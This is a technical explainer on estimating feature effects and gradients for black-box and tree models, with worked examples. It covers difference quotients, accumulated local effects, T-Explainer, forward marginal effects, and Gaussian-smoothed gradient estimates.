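A k-nearest-neighbour regressor predicts the average outcome of the k training examples closest to x. *Nearest Neighbour Based Estimates of Gradients* (2020) calls this a "local constant" estimator. The prediction changes only when one example replaces another among the nearest k. The jump is the difference between their outcomes, divided by k.

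### Averaging over many inputs

The mean in the table is 2 at every step size. To see why, take h no larger than 5 and an income drawn evenly from the scale. The step crosses a jump if the income lies within h below one, which has probability h/5. The quotient is then 10/h, and otherwise it is 0. So

- mean = (h/5)·(10/h) = 2
- mean of the square = (h/5)·(100/h²) = 100/(5h)
- variance = 100/(5h) − 4

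At h = 0.1, the quotient is 0 for 98% of applicants and 100 for the other 2%. The average is 2, which is correct, but no single applicant's quotient is close to 2. Small steps can therefore give an accurate average over many inputs while giving a useless attribution for an individual input.

The order of averaging and taking the limit matters. If h shrinks to 0 first, every applicant's quotient becomes 0, and so does the average. Averaging first gives 2 at every h, so the limit is also 2. For a smooth model with a bounded gradient, both orders give the same answer.

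Smaller steps also require averaging over more applicants, because the variance grows like 1/h, as it did for random labels with a shared seed. A standard error of 0.2 requires about 400 independent applicants at h = 1 and 4,900 at h = 0.1.

The reliability of the average depends on how the inputs are spread. With a tiny step, the average equals the sum of the jump heights, each multiplied by the density of inputs just below that jump. If every applicant in the data worked for one employer that paid 44.9, the average at h = 0.1 would be 100.

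Scholbeck and colleagues recommend reporting the change in prediction without dividing by the step (a "forward marginal effect"). They also suggest using the variance of these differences to judge what share of the steps crossed a jump. On the staircase with h = 1, the differences have mean 2 and variance 16, so their mean square is 2² + 16 = 20. If all jumps have the same height, that height is 20/2 = 10, and the share of steps that crossed one is 2/10.

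For a single applicant, an alternative is to average over random perturbations of that one input, which spreads each jump over a chosen width.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, turned averaged differences into a method called accumulated local effects (ALE). It draws one curve per feature for the whole model, and doesn't produce attributions for individual inputs. For feature i and a dataset of N inputs, it works like this:

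1. Cut the range of the feature into K bins with edges z₀ < z₁ < … < z_K. Apley puts the edges at quantiles, so that every bin holds about N/K inputs.
2. For each input, query the model twice, with feature i moved to the left and right edges of its bin and the other features unchanged. Subtract the two outputs.
3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and subtract a constant so that the curve has mean zero over the data.

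Write f(z, rest of m) for the model's output when feature i is set to z and the other features are those of input m. Let N_k be the number of inputs in bin k, and k(x) the bin that contains x. Then

Accumulated local effects (ALE) divide a feature's range into bins and add up the average change in the model's output across each bin, up to and including the bin that contains x, then subtract a constant: ALE(x) = Σ from k = 1 to k(x) of (1/N_k) · Σ over inputs m in bin k of [f(z_k, rest of m) − f(z_{k−1}, rest of m)] − constant. Here k(x) is the bin that contains x, N_k is the number of inputs in bin k, and z_{k−1} and z_k are the bin's edges. Each difference in brackets is the change in the output f when the feature moves from the lower edge to the upper edge and the input's other features stay fixed.

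The formula contains no derivative. For trees, Apley suggests defining the theoretical effect by averaging finite differences before letting the increments shrink, the order that gave 2 in the staircase example. A variant called DALE replaces the differences with exact derivatives, so on a tree it would return a flat line for every feature.

The bins also cover the axis without gaps, so in a model with one feature, every jump falls inside exactly one bin. The accumulated curve therefore equals the model's output at every bin edge, up to a constant, however narrow the bins are. Dividing each bin's average difference by its width would give an erratic slope. Apley advises against plotting unaccumulated differences for pairs of features, because differencing amplifies a tree's discontinuities, while summing tends to smooth them.

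Partial dependence, the older standard method, sets the feature to each grid value for every input in the dataset and averages the predictions. When features are correlated, this evaluates the model at combinations that never occur. Apley showed the problem with 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁ and an outcome of x₁ + x₂². A regression tree with 100 leaves fitted the data well, but its partial dependence curves were badly wrong because they used predictions for corners of the square that held no data. The ALE curves came close to the true line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂, since ALE never moves an input further than the width of its bin.

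For N records, ALE takes 2N queries per feature regardless of the number of bins, while partial dependence takes K·N, where K is the number of grid points. Apley used both methods to explain a boosted model of 6,000 trees that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, using census records of 30,162 people. Each ALE curve took about 9 seconds with 500 bins, and each partial dependence curve took about 9 minutes with 100 grid points. The ALE curve for age rose until about 50 and then declined, although the model's derivative with respect to age is zero almost everywhere.

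### How wide to make the bins

Bin width acts as the step size. A narrow bin holds few inputs, and few of its differences cross a jump. For example, suppose an applicant's other features shift the thresholds of the credit score, so that the score is 10·floor((x + u)/5), where x is income and u is spread evenly between 0 and 5, independently of income. Take 1,000 applicants with incomes spread evenly from 0 to 100. The true average slope is 2 and the true total rise is 200.

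| Bin width | Applicants per bin | Standard deviation of the slope in one bin | Standard deviation of the total rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.7 | 19 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With bins of width 1, the slope in any one bin is off by more than half its true value, but the accumulated curve is off by only about 6% at its far end because errors in different bins partly cancel. So the overall shape of an ALE curve for a tree ensemble is more reliable than its small wiggles.

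Wide bins look ideal in this example only because the average slope is constant. When it varies, a wide bin averages over the variation and hides the shape of the effect. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where no single width works. A feature has a sinusoidal effect over half its range and none over the other half, and the dataset has 60 points. Five equal bins gave a biased curve, and 50 gave a very noisy one. The paper's method chooses variable bin widths automatically, and it used six bins for the sinusoidal half and one for the flat half. However, it measures local effects with derivatives, so a tree would need finite differences instead.

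Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) derive the bias and variance of the ALE estimate in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*. If the model was not trained on the data used for the estimate and no bin is empty, the estimate is unbiased for the effect defined by those bins. The only remaining error in expectation is a "discretization bias", which vanishes as the bins narrow. In their simulations, ALE was especially sensitive to sample size. Using training data instead of held-out data made a negligible difference to the bias, so it was usually worthwhile to use the larger training set.

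An accurate average can also mislead. *RHALE* gives the example of an outcome that contains −5x₂ when a third feature is negative and +5x₂ when it is positive. The ALE curve for x₂ is flat, as if x₂ had no effect, although every prediction depends on it strongly. Gkolemis and colleagues therefore plot the standard deviation of the local effects next to the average. For a tree model and narrow bins, that standard deviation would be large even without an interaction, because most differences are 0 and a few are large.

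### The slope of the model and the slope of the relationship

The staircase model was presumably trained on data about borrowers, and creditworthiness probably doesn't jump at an income of exactly 45. The model slope describes how the fitted model's output changes with a feature, while the underlying slope describes how the average outcome changes with that feature in the population that supplied the training data. A smooth, accurate model can still get the underlying slope wrong, because its output can stay close to the average outcome while wiggling around it.

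Suppose the underlying relationship is g(x) = 2x − 5, which stays within 5 points of the staircase. Its slope of 2 implies that another $100 of income adds 0.2 points. Under the model, however, the applicant at 44.9 would gain 10 points and the applicant at 42 would gain none. Someone who wants to know about their own score needs the model's behaviour, including the jumps, while a researcher who studies credit risk would treat the jumps as artefacts.

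ALE describes the fitted model, as Apley states. Heiß and colleagues split the distance between an estimated curve and the underlying effect into model bias, model variance, estimation bias and estimation variance. If the purpose is to explain the model, only the two estimation terms are errors, so a strange bend in the model itself belongs in the explanation.

A finite difference of the model can also estimate the slope of the underlying function g if the step h is long enough. If the model differs from g by at most e everywhere, then e replaces the output error ε, and the forward quotients of the two functions differ by at most 2e/h. For the staircase, e is 5, which gives the 10/h found earlier.

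For the quotient to converge to the true slope, the step h has to shrink more slowly than the model's error. Suppose the lender retrains on more and more data, so that the stairs narrow to width w with jumps of 2w. The model's error is then at most w. If h shrinks in proportion to w, say h = w/2, the quotient is always 0 or 4, so it does not converge to the slope of g even though the model converges to g. If h shrinks more slowly, as h = √w, the quotient's error is at most 2√w. With w = 0.01, the step is 0.1 and the estimated slope is within 0.2 of the truth for every applicant.

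Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, prove a result of this kind for A2D2E, a relative of ALE. They rewrite the effect in each ALE bin as an average of difference quotients multiplied by the bin width. A2D2E queries the model at all the corners of a small cube around each input, instead of at two points. It works for models without derivatives, such as nearest neighbours. Its curve converges to the ALE curve of the underlying relationship if the bins and the cube shrink while the model's largest error, divided by the cube's edge length, goes to zero. In simulations it was more accurate than ALE-based methods, especially when features were strongly correlated. But a cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so 20 features would require about a million queries per input.

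### Average gradients from non-parametric regressors

Kpotufe, Boularias and colleagues (2016), in *Gradients Weights improve Regression and Classification*, set out to estimate the slope of the unknown relationship between the features and the outcome. They wanted to improve methods that predict from nearby examples by stretching the axes of features along which the outcome varies a lot and shrinking the others. This required the average absolute slope for each feature.

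They first fit a kernel regressor, which predicts a weighted average of the training outcomes within a distance b of x, called the bandwidth. Calling this regressor f̂, they compute for each feature i the average over the training inputs of

|f̂(x + h·eᵢ) − f̂(x − h·eᵢ)| / (2h),

counting as zero any input with too little data near either query point. They point out that the slope doesn't have to be right everywhere, only on average.

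Their error bound has four parts: the regressor's error divided by h, the change in the true slope within a distance h, the share of inputs within h of the edge of the data, and ordinary sampling error. The regressor's error in turn has a bias proportional to b and a noise term of order 1/√(N·b^d), up to logarithms. The estimate therefore converges if

- h → 0
- b/h → 0
- (N/log N)·b^d·h² → ∞

The last two conditions make the bias and the noise small relative to the step. All three hold, for example, if b is proportional to 1/log N and h is proportional to √b. If both constants of proportionality are 1 and the data have a total width of 1, the step is 0.38 for a thousand data points and still 0.27 for a million.

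The factor b^d makes the guarantee weak in high dimensions. Kpotufe and colleagues used robot-arm data with 21 features, where even a bandwidth of 0.5 gives a b^d of about one in two million. In most of their experiments they set h = b/2, which keeps b/h at 2 and so doesn't satisfy the second condition. The reweighted methods still predicted significantly better, and tuning h improved them further. This is evidence that the estimates are useful for ranking features, but it doesn't show that the slopes themselves are accurate.

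Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation that flattened the ALE curve for x₂, but it also stops spurious jumps from cancelling. Suppose the credit score dipped on every stair, falling by 10 points and recovering 1 thousand dollars later. When the two query points are less than 1 thousand dollars apart, the average signed quotient is still 2, but the average absolute quotient is 6, because each stair now has three jumps. When they are 5 thousand dollars apart, both averages are 2.

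Squaring the difference quotients is riskier still. Trivedi, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, use the same differences to estimate a d × d matrix, the average of the gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Its diagonal holds the average squared slopes, and its eigenvectors give the directions along which the outcome varies most, including combinations of features. On the staircase, the average squared quotient is 20/h for h up to 5. At h = 0.1 it is 200, while the correct value is 4, and more averaging does not correct the error. Trivedi and colleagues accordingly require stricter conditions, b/h² → 0 and (N/log N)·b^d·h⁴ → ∞. In their proof, the error of each gradient estimate is multiplied by the size of the gradient, and the bounds on both contain a factor of 1/h.

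The matrix is useful when the relevant directions don't line up with the features. Trivedi and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 50 features of very unequal importance. One weight per feature worked well until they rotated the data, while the matrix worked almost as well after the rotation as before. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* estimates the same kind of matrix from class probabilities. Its analysis also targets the underlying probabilities, and requires h to shrink while m·h² grows without limit, where m is the number of probe points.

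The local linear estimator in *Nearest Neighbour Based Estimates of Gradients* estimates the underlying gradient at a single input x without differencing a model. It fits a linear function to the outcomes of the k training examples nearest to x and uses the coefficients as the gradient. Trivedi and colleagues describe local linear fits as optimal but often too computationally demanding, because each input requires inverting a large matrix. Since the fit uses the training outcomes and not the model's output, it would give the same answer for every model trained on those data.

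## Two explanation methods built on differences: T-Explainer and forward marginal effects

T-Explainer and forward marginal effects both explain a prediction by changing feature values and comparing the model's outputs, but they choose the size of the change, or step, differently. T-Explainer estimates the gradient, so it searches for a step that makes the estimate accurate. With a forward marginal effect, the step comes from the question being asked, such as how a patient's predicted risk would change if the patient weighed 5 kg less. This difference matters most for tree models, which have no useful gradient to estimate.

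### How T-Explainer chooses its step

A T-Explainer explanation consists of d central quotients, one per feature, which share a single step size h. Ortigossa and colleagues choose h by a binary search between a lower limit h_min and an upper limit h_max:

1. Try the midpoint h of the current search interval.
2. Estimate all d slopes with central quotients at that h.
3. Move the whole input by h, subtract the change that the slopes predict, and compare the result with f(x). The squared difference is the cost.
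4. If the cost exceeds a constant C times the square of the interval's lower end, the step is too long, so h becomes the new upper end.
5. Otherwise, if the slopes have vanished, h becomes the new lower end, which makes the next trial step longer.
6. Otherwise, stop if the cost has barely changed since the last round. If it has changed, make h the new lower end and continue, up to a maximum number of rounds.

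Each round takes 2d + 1 new queries, so ten rounds with 20 features take about 411 queries, including one for f(x). In a timing test with 16 features, T-Explainer took about as long as KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, and longer than the default SHAP software.

The lower limit h_min is the smallest distance between any two records in the dataset. This ties the step size to the spacing of the data, which is sensible for a model trained on those records. But two identical records would make h_min zero. The distance is also measured across all features, while each difference quotient changes only one. With many features, even the closest two records can be far apart, so h_min can be a large step for a single feature.

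The cost in step 3 does not measure the error of a central quotient. With one feature, the difference before squaring is

[f(x + h) + f(x − h)]/2 − f(x),

which is about ½·f″(x)·h². The truncation error of a central quotient depends on the third derivative instead. For a quadratic model the quotient is exact at every step, but the cost is positive and can make the search shorten the step for no reason. For sin(x) at x = 0 the cost is zero at every step, although a step of 1 gives a slope of 0.84 when the true slope is 1. The search also contains no estimate of output noise, so h_min and the check for vanished slopes are its only protection against a step that is too short.

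The search also does not always return a small step. On a nearly linear model, it accepts the first midpoint, raises the lower end of the interval, and stops at the next midpoint, about three quarters of the way to h_max. This is harmless if the model is linear over that distance.

The check for vanished slopes is meant to catch zero slopes, which could hide important features. Ortigossa and colleagues describe it as testing whether the matrix of slopes has full rank. For a model with one output, that matrix has a single row, so the check passes if any feature has a nonzero slope. In a tree, the other features may still get zero slopes because their nearest splits lie beyond the shared step.

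A single split can also keep the search from meeting its stopping rule. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, C is 1, the search covers steps from 0.01 to 0.5, and the predicted probability rises by 0.5 at a split 0.1 above x. Every trial step longer than 0.1 crosses the split and has a cost of 0.0625, which is above the threshold, so the search shortens the step. Every shorter step gives a slope of zero, so the check lengthens it. The step length therefore approaches 0.1, much as the noise-based search of Shi and colleagues converges on a split. The search returns a slope of about 2.5 if it runs out of rounds after the fourth, but 0 if it runs out after the fifth. It can stop more easily on an ensemble with many small jumps, because crossing one may leave the cost below the threshold.

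### Results on boosted trees and neural networks

Ortigossa and colleagues tested T-Explainer on an ensemble of 500 boosted trees and two synthetic datasets of 1,000 records each. One dataset had four features, two of them pure noise, and the other had 20. They compared T-Explainer with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees, and with LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs at random points near the input.

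Their main measure, relative input instability, is the relative change in the attributions divided by the relative change in the input when the input is perturbed slightly. A value of 29 means, roughly, that a 1% change in the input changes the attributions by 29%. Relative output instability divides by the relative change in the prediction instead. Lower values are better for both, and the table gives the means.

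| Method | Input instability, 4 features | Input instability, 20 features | Output instability, 4 features | Output instability, 20 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-Explainer | 111.4 | 28.95 | 38,904 | 35,596 |
| TreeSHAP | 38.0 | 37.83 | 8,226 | 64,204 |
| LIME | 200.4 | 143.6 | 86,050 | 350,000 |

TreeSHAP was about three times as stable as T-Explainer on the dataset with four features, but T-Explainer was moderately more stable on the one with 20. With only one dataset of each size, it is hard to know whether the number of features explains the reversal. The stability measure divides by the original attributions, so a meaningless change in an attribution close to zero can dominate the result.

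Part of T-Explainer's stability comes from the size of its step, h. The test perturbations were at most h_min/2 long, and h is never smaller than h_min. A central difference quotient uses the model's outputs at the two ends of an interval of length 2h, and shifting that interval by at most h/2 leaves it overlapping at least three quarters of the original. The test therefore gives little evidence of how much the explanation changes between inputs that are further apart.

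T-Explainer uses no random numbers, so it returned identical attributions on repeated runs, while LIME's varied slightly. Repeatability is useful, but it is not evidence of accuracy. A rule that assigned 1 to every feature of every input would be repeatable and would also have zero input and output instability. TreeSHAP, a less artificial example, was just as repeatable in these tests. But Filom's *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* presents two decision trees that compute the same function and get different feature rankings from path-dependent TreeSHAP. Finite differences use only the model's outputs, so with the same step they would give both trees the same ranking.

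Ortigossa and colleagues report only stability for the boosted trees. They tested faithfulness on neural networks by keeping an input's top-ranked features, setting the rest to zero, and measuring how close the new prediction was to the original. A score of 1 means the prediction did not change. With four features, T-Explainer did best when they kept one (0.73 against 0.61 for SHAP), and SHAP did best when they kept two (0.84 against 0.73 for T-Explainer). With 20 features and nine kept, SHAP scored higher than T-Explainer (0.67 against 0.57).

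All the tests on real data used neural networks as well. Ortigossa and colleagues say they used networks because some competing methods work only on them and because networks meet T-Explainer's requirement that the model be differentiable. T-Explainer was competitive, but no method consistently did best. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, T-Explainer's mean input instability was 8.49 for a network with three hidden layers, against 3.84 for LIME and 4.21 for Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline. For a network with five hidden layers, T-Explainer had the lowest mean, 5.37, against 7.21 for Integrated Gradients.

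Ortigossa and colleagues call T-Explainer's results on trees promising, but say that its support for tree models is unfinished and that they are designing a way to compute gradients for them. They also observed unstable differences near decision boundaries. So far, the evidence for using T-Explainer on trees is limited to a few stability scores from synthetic data.

### The constant term and the consistency proof

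T-Explainer presents its slopes φᵢ as part of an additive formula,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

where z is a small displacement from x and φ₀ is the model's average prediction over the training data. Ortigossa and colleagues state that the gap between f(x + z) and g(z) shrinks like the square of the length of z, as Taylor's theorem guarantees for a smooth function. But Taylor's theorem requires the constant term to be f(x). If an applicant has a predicted default risk of 0.9 and the average is 0.2, the formula gives 0.2 at z = 0, which is wrong by 0.7 before anything has moved. Replacing φ₀ with f(x) repairs the formula and leaves the slopes unchanged.

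The average prediction is the right constant for SHAP because SHAP attributions add up to the difference between a prediction and the average. Slopes don't add up to this difference. They have different units, such as risk per year and risk per dollar, so their sum is meaningless unless each slope is first multiplied by a change in its feature.

This makes one of the paper's experiments hard to interpret. The experiment measures how often the average prediction plus the attributions comes within 0.1 of the model's output. For a network with four features, T-Explainer passed on 56% of inputs and SHAP on 43%. SHAP's attributions should pass this test almost every time by construction, so its low score suggests a problem with the measure or the set-up.

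Ortigossa and colleagues also set out to prove that T-Explainer satisfies consistency, a property from the SHAP literature. Consistency requires that if every small change to feature i, in either direction, changes model A's output more than model B's, then A's attribution for that feature is strictly larger than B's. The proof divides both output changes by the size of the change in the feature and lets that size go to zero.

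However, a strict inequality can become an equality in the limit. For example, any change in x from 0 increases A(x) = x² and leaves B(x) = 0 unchanged, but both functions have zero slope at x = 0.

The proof overlooks that dividing by a negative distance reverses the inequality, and this gap can't be closed under the stated assumptions. If A's output changes by more than B's in both directions, then A − B has a local minimum at x. A differentiable function has zero slope at a local minimum, so the two models always get equal attributions, and the strict inequality never holds. Consistency is therefore no reason to prefer the slopes, though the flaw in the proof doesn't make them wrong.

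### Forward marginal effects

A forward marginal effect (FME) is the change in the model's output when chosen features move by chosen amounts:

FME = f(x + h) − f(x).

Here h is a vector with the step for each feature that changes and zeros elsewhere. If the model's predicted risk rises by 0.05 when age rises by ten years, the FME is 0.05, whatever the model predicts for the ages in between. Scholbeck and colleagues don't present this undivided difference as an approximation to a derivative, so it has no truncation error.

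Applied statisticians have long reported "marginal effects", usually as derivatives. Readers tend to interpret a derivative as the effect of a one-unit change, which is correct only for a linear function. Scholbeck and colleagues show a nonlinear curve for which following the tangent for one unit gives an error almost as large as the actual change in the prediction.

Leaving out the division also has practical advantages. If each output has an error of at most ε, the FME is off by at most 2ε at any step size, so rounding probabilities to two decimals changes the FME by at most 0.01. Jumps also have a bounded effect, because a step that crosses a single split gives an FME equal to the height of the jump.

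The user still has to choose the step, and the choice depends on the purpose. In Scholbeck and colleagues' example of body weight, a change of 1 kg is more natural than 1 g but may have little physiological effect, so 5 kg could be more informative for a patient who is thinking about losing weight. When there is no such context, they suggest one unit of the recorded data, one standard deviation, or a percentage of the interquartile range. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) present *fmeffects*, an R package for these calculations. They list the choice of step as a limitation of the method and recommend reasoning about it in advance. They also caution that an FME describes associations within the model, so it can't show that losing 5 kg would lower the patient's actual risk.

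Feature rankings also depend on the step sizes. In the linear blood-pressure model, with slopes of 0.5 per year and 0.8 per kilogram, steps of one year and one kilogram give effects of 0.5 and 0.8, so weight ranks first. Steps of ten years and 5 kg give effects of 5 and 4, so age ranks first. An FME is therefore easier to defend as the answer to a particular question than as a general measure of importance.

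An FME can be computed for a change in several features at once, which captures interactions that separate steps miss. If f(x) = x₁·x₂ and the input is (2, 3), raising x₁ by 1 adds 3 to the output and raising x₂ by 1 adds 2. Raising both takes the output from 6 to 12, an increase of 6, which is one more than the sum of the separate effects. A linear estimate from the gradient at that point, (3, 2), also gives 5. But a joint FME is a single number for the whole set of features, with no rule for dividing it among them.

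Each record in a dataset has its own FME, and the usual summary is the mean. Scholbeck and colleagues argue against relying on a single mean when the effects vary widely. They instead fit a regression tree that predicts the FMEs from the features, so that each leaf holds records with similar effects. They then report a mean and a confidence interval for each leaf. Löwe and colleagues warn that these subgroups can change considerably with the data. The intervals are also likely to be too narrow if they are computed from the same records used to define the subgroups, because the tree's splits are chosen to make the effects within each leaf similar.

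### The non-linearity measure

An FME uses only the predictions at the two ends of the step. If ten more years of age raise a patient's predicted diabetes risk by 5 percentage points, five more years may not raise it by 2.5 points, since the whole increase could come in the ninth year. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore report a non-linearity measure (NLM) alongside the FME. Despite the name, a higher NLM means the model is closer to linear along the step.

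Let t be the completed fraction of the step, from 0 to 1. The straight line between the two ends has the value f(x) + t·FME, and f̄ is the model's average output along the way. Then

NLM = 1 − ∫₀¹ [f(x + t·h) − f(x) − t·FME]² dt / ∫₀¹ [f(x + t·h) − f̄]² dt.

This is the familiar R² of regression, with integrals in place of sums over data points. It is 1 if the model is exactly linear along the step, 0 if the straight line fits no better than the constant f̄, and negative if the line fits worse. Three unit steps on f(x) = x² cover most of that range:

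| Step | FME | NLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| from 1 to 2 | 3 | 0.96 |
| from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | −5 |

In the last row, the output falls by 0.25 and then rises back to its starting value. The FME of 0 is therefore correct, but on its own it could be misread as no effect.

Scholbeck and colleagues treat 0 as a firm lower bound for calling an effect linear. They use a stricter threshold of 0.9 to find the range of steps over which the model can be treated as approximately linear, and they acknowledge that the right threshold is debatable.

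Trees seldom reach 0.9 unless the step crosses several splits. If the output is flat except for one jump at a fraction a of the step, the integrals give

NLM = 2 − 1/(3a(1 − a)).

With a single jump, the largest possible value is 0.67, when the jump lies exactly halfway along the step. A jump a tenth of the way along gives −1.7. With n equal jumps, evenly spaced with half a gap at either end, the value is 1 − 1/(n² + 2), so three jumps give 0.91 and ten give 0.99. The measure is a useful check on the step size for a tree model, since a high value means the step is long enough for the jumps to resemble a slope. If the step stays inside one leaf, both integrals are zero and the measure is undefined.

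The measure takes more queries than the FME itself, which needs only two. Löwe and colleagues suggest approximating the integrals with Simpson's rule, which evaluates the model at evenly spaced points along the step. Eleven points would locate a jump in a tree's predictions only to within a tenth of the step, so the result can be noticeably off.

When several features change, the NLM describes only the straight path along which they all change in proportion. For f(x) = x₁·x₂ and a step from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output after a fraction t of the step is t², so the NLM is 0.63. Making half of both changes therefore produces a quarter of the effect. The NLM does not show that changing only one of the features would have no effect.

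### Trees, forests and the edge of the data

Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate the advantage for tree models with a single-feature decision tree. At x = −2.5 the output is flat, so the derivative is zero. A step of h = 1 crosses a jump to a lower value, so the FME is negative. The FME measures how the prediction changes when x increases by one unit, which the derivative can't. A shorter step could give zero, which would also be correct for that smaller change. T-Explainer estimates a slope, so it has to treat the same zero as a failure and lengthen the step.

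A longer step is also more likely to leave the region where the model had training data. Scholbeck and colleagues drew a feature x uniformly from −5 to 5, set the outcome to x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and trained a random forest on the data. They then computed FMEs with a step of 1. For x above 4, the step ended beyond 5, where the forest had no training data, and the FMEs became irregular.

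This happens because every tree returns the value of its outermost leaf beyond the last training point, so the forest's prediction stops rising. For example, an ideal forest might follow x² up to x = 5 and stay at 25 from there on. At x = 4, a step of 1 raises its output by 9, the same as x². At x = 4.5, the same step raises the forest's output by 4.75, while x² rises by 10. At x = 4.9, the figures are about 1 and 10.8. Someone reading these effects would conclude that the feature loses influence near x = 5, when its true influence is still growing.

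The FMEs above 4 still describe changes in the forest's predictions exactly, but they don't show how x relates to the outcome. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend interpreting such effects with caution or dropping the observation. According to its documentation on R-universe, the R package fmeffects has an "envelope" option that leaves out numerical steps it classifies as extrapolation. Checking each feature against its own range would be enough in the forest example, but it would miss unrealistic combinations of values that are each within range.

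T-Explainer has the same problem with large steps, and Ortigossa and colleagues require its perturbations to stay within the normalized range of the data.

### Jitter and retraining, or direct replacement

The two methods also treat categories very differently. Datasets often store a category as a set of columns that contain 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others, a format known as one-hot encoding. There is nothing between 0 and 1 in the data, and Ortigossa and colleagues note that a gradient-based explainer can wrongly assign zero importance to such columns. Their solution is to make the columns continuous:

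1. Copy the training data and add a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to every 0 and 1 in the one-hot columns.
2. Rescale those columns to the range of the numerical features.
3. Copy the model and train the copy further on the altered data.
4. Run T-Explainer on the retrained copy.

This requires the training data and a model the user can retrain, so it is impossible with query access alone. The attributions also describe the retrained copy rather than the original model. Ortigossa and colleagues found that a jitter of 0.1 preserved accuracy, but two equally accurate models can have different slopes.

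A more basic objection is that the jitter is random and unrelated to the outcome, so the best possible predictor would ignore it. Before rescaling, that predictor would be flat from −0.1 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1.1, and would change only in the gap between, where there are no data. Its slope near 1 would be zero however much the category mattered. A neural network usually changes smoothly across the gap and may have some slope near 1, but that slope depends on how the network happens to interpolate. The quotient also changes one column at a time, so it evaluates inputs with, say, 95% membership in one category and none in another.

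For a forward marginal effect, the user switches the recorded category to another one. This takes two queries and no retraining, and it works the same way for a tree, a network or a remote service. The user can also change numerical features at the same time. With a model of bicycle rentals, for example, a user could switch the season from winter to summer and raise the temperature by 15 degrees, which avoids querying the model about a freezing summer day.

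When averaging the effect of switching records to a given category, Löwe and colleagues leave out records already in that category, because their effect is zero. In their data on daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., they estimate the effect of rain by switching only the dry days to rain. If a fifth of days were rainy and switching each of the others to rain reduced rentals by 1,000, including the rainy days would lower the average reduction to 800. Because the averages for two categories come from different sets of days, a difference between them may partly reflect which days were included.

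Direct replacement doesn't produce a single attribution for a categorical feature. With k categories, each record has k − 1 possible replacements, and their effects can have opposite signs. To rank "season" against temperature, a user must first choose one replacement or decide how to combine the effects.

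## Estimating a gradient from random perturbations

A method can move every feature at once by random amounts, rather than moving one feature by a chosen step. It repeats this many times and scores each feature by how the output varied with it. This gives a well-defined slope even for a decision tree, but the number of queries needed for an accurate estimate grows with the number of features.

The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) credits the best-known analysis of this approach to Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny (2017), but notes that the idea is much older. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, lists among the forerunners the random search methods of Matyas and Rastrigin and a finite-difference procedure that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1952. These researchers all wanted to minimize functions rather than explain models, which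 affects how much error is tolerable.

### The smoothed function

Let u be a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, so that σu is a random perturbation in which each feature moves by about σ. The smoothed function is the average output over such perturbations:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σu)].

To find its gradient, write the average as an integral over the perturbed input z = x + σu:

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(z)·p(z − x) dz, where p(v) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2)·exp(−‖v‖²/(2σ²)).

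The input x now appears only inside the density p, so differentiating with respect to x doesn't involve any derivative of f. The gradient of p(z − x) with respect to x is p(z − x)·(z − x)/σ², and (z − x)/σ² equals u/σ. Therefore

∇f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σu)·u]/σ.

The right-hand side contains only model outputs and the random numbers that produced them. Because u has mean zero, the slope for feature i is the covariance between the output and uᵢ, divided by σ. The slope is positive if the output tends to be higher when feature i moves up. *On Gradient-Like Explanation under a Black-Box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) uses the same identity for image explanations and derives it by differentiating the logarithm of the density.

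The derivation requires only that the averages exist, which they do for any bounded output. Even if the model has kinks or jumps, f_σ has a gradient at every input, so the random estimate for a tree converges to a definite value as the number of queries grows.

If f is differentiable, ∇f_σ(x) is also the average of ∇f(x + σu), which the SmoothGrad method computes from a network's gradients. For a quadratic model, this average equals the gradient at x exactly. More generally, if the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, ∇f_σ(x) differs from ∇f(x) by at most Lσ√d. The factor √d appears because perturbing each of the d features by about σ typically moves the input a distance of about σ√d. With σ = 0.1 and 100 features, that distance is about 1.

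### A single threshold

The simplest tree has one feature and one split. Let f(x) = 1 when x > 0 and 0 otherwise. The smoothed function is the probability that x + σu is positive, which is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its slope is

φ(x/σ)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density. The slope depends heavily on σ:

| x | σ | Smoothed slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |
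| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.000015 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.99 |

At a fixed distance from the threshold, the slope is largest when σ equals that distance. If σ is much smaller, the slope is close to zero, and if σ is much larger, the jump is spread so widely that the slope is again small. A smoothed slope therefore gives most weight to splits about σ away, so the choice of σ determines which splits count as local.

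A very small σ also makes the slope hard to estimate. At x = 0.5 with σ = 0.1, only about one perturbation in 3.5 million crosses the threshold. The average of 0.000015 comes entirely from these rare perturbations, which contribute about 50 each, so a sample of practical size would almost certainly miss them.

The credit score from earlier, which gains 10 points with every 5 thousand dollars of income, adds up many thresholds. Its smoothed slopes for the same two applicants are:

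| σ | Slope at x = 42 | Slope at x = 44.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 24 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 3.97 |
| 2.5 | 1.98 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

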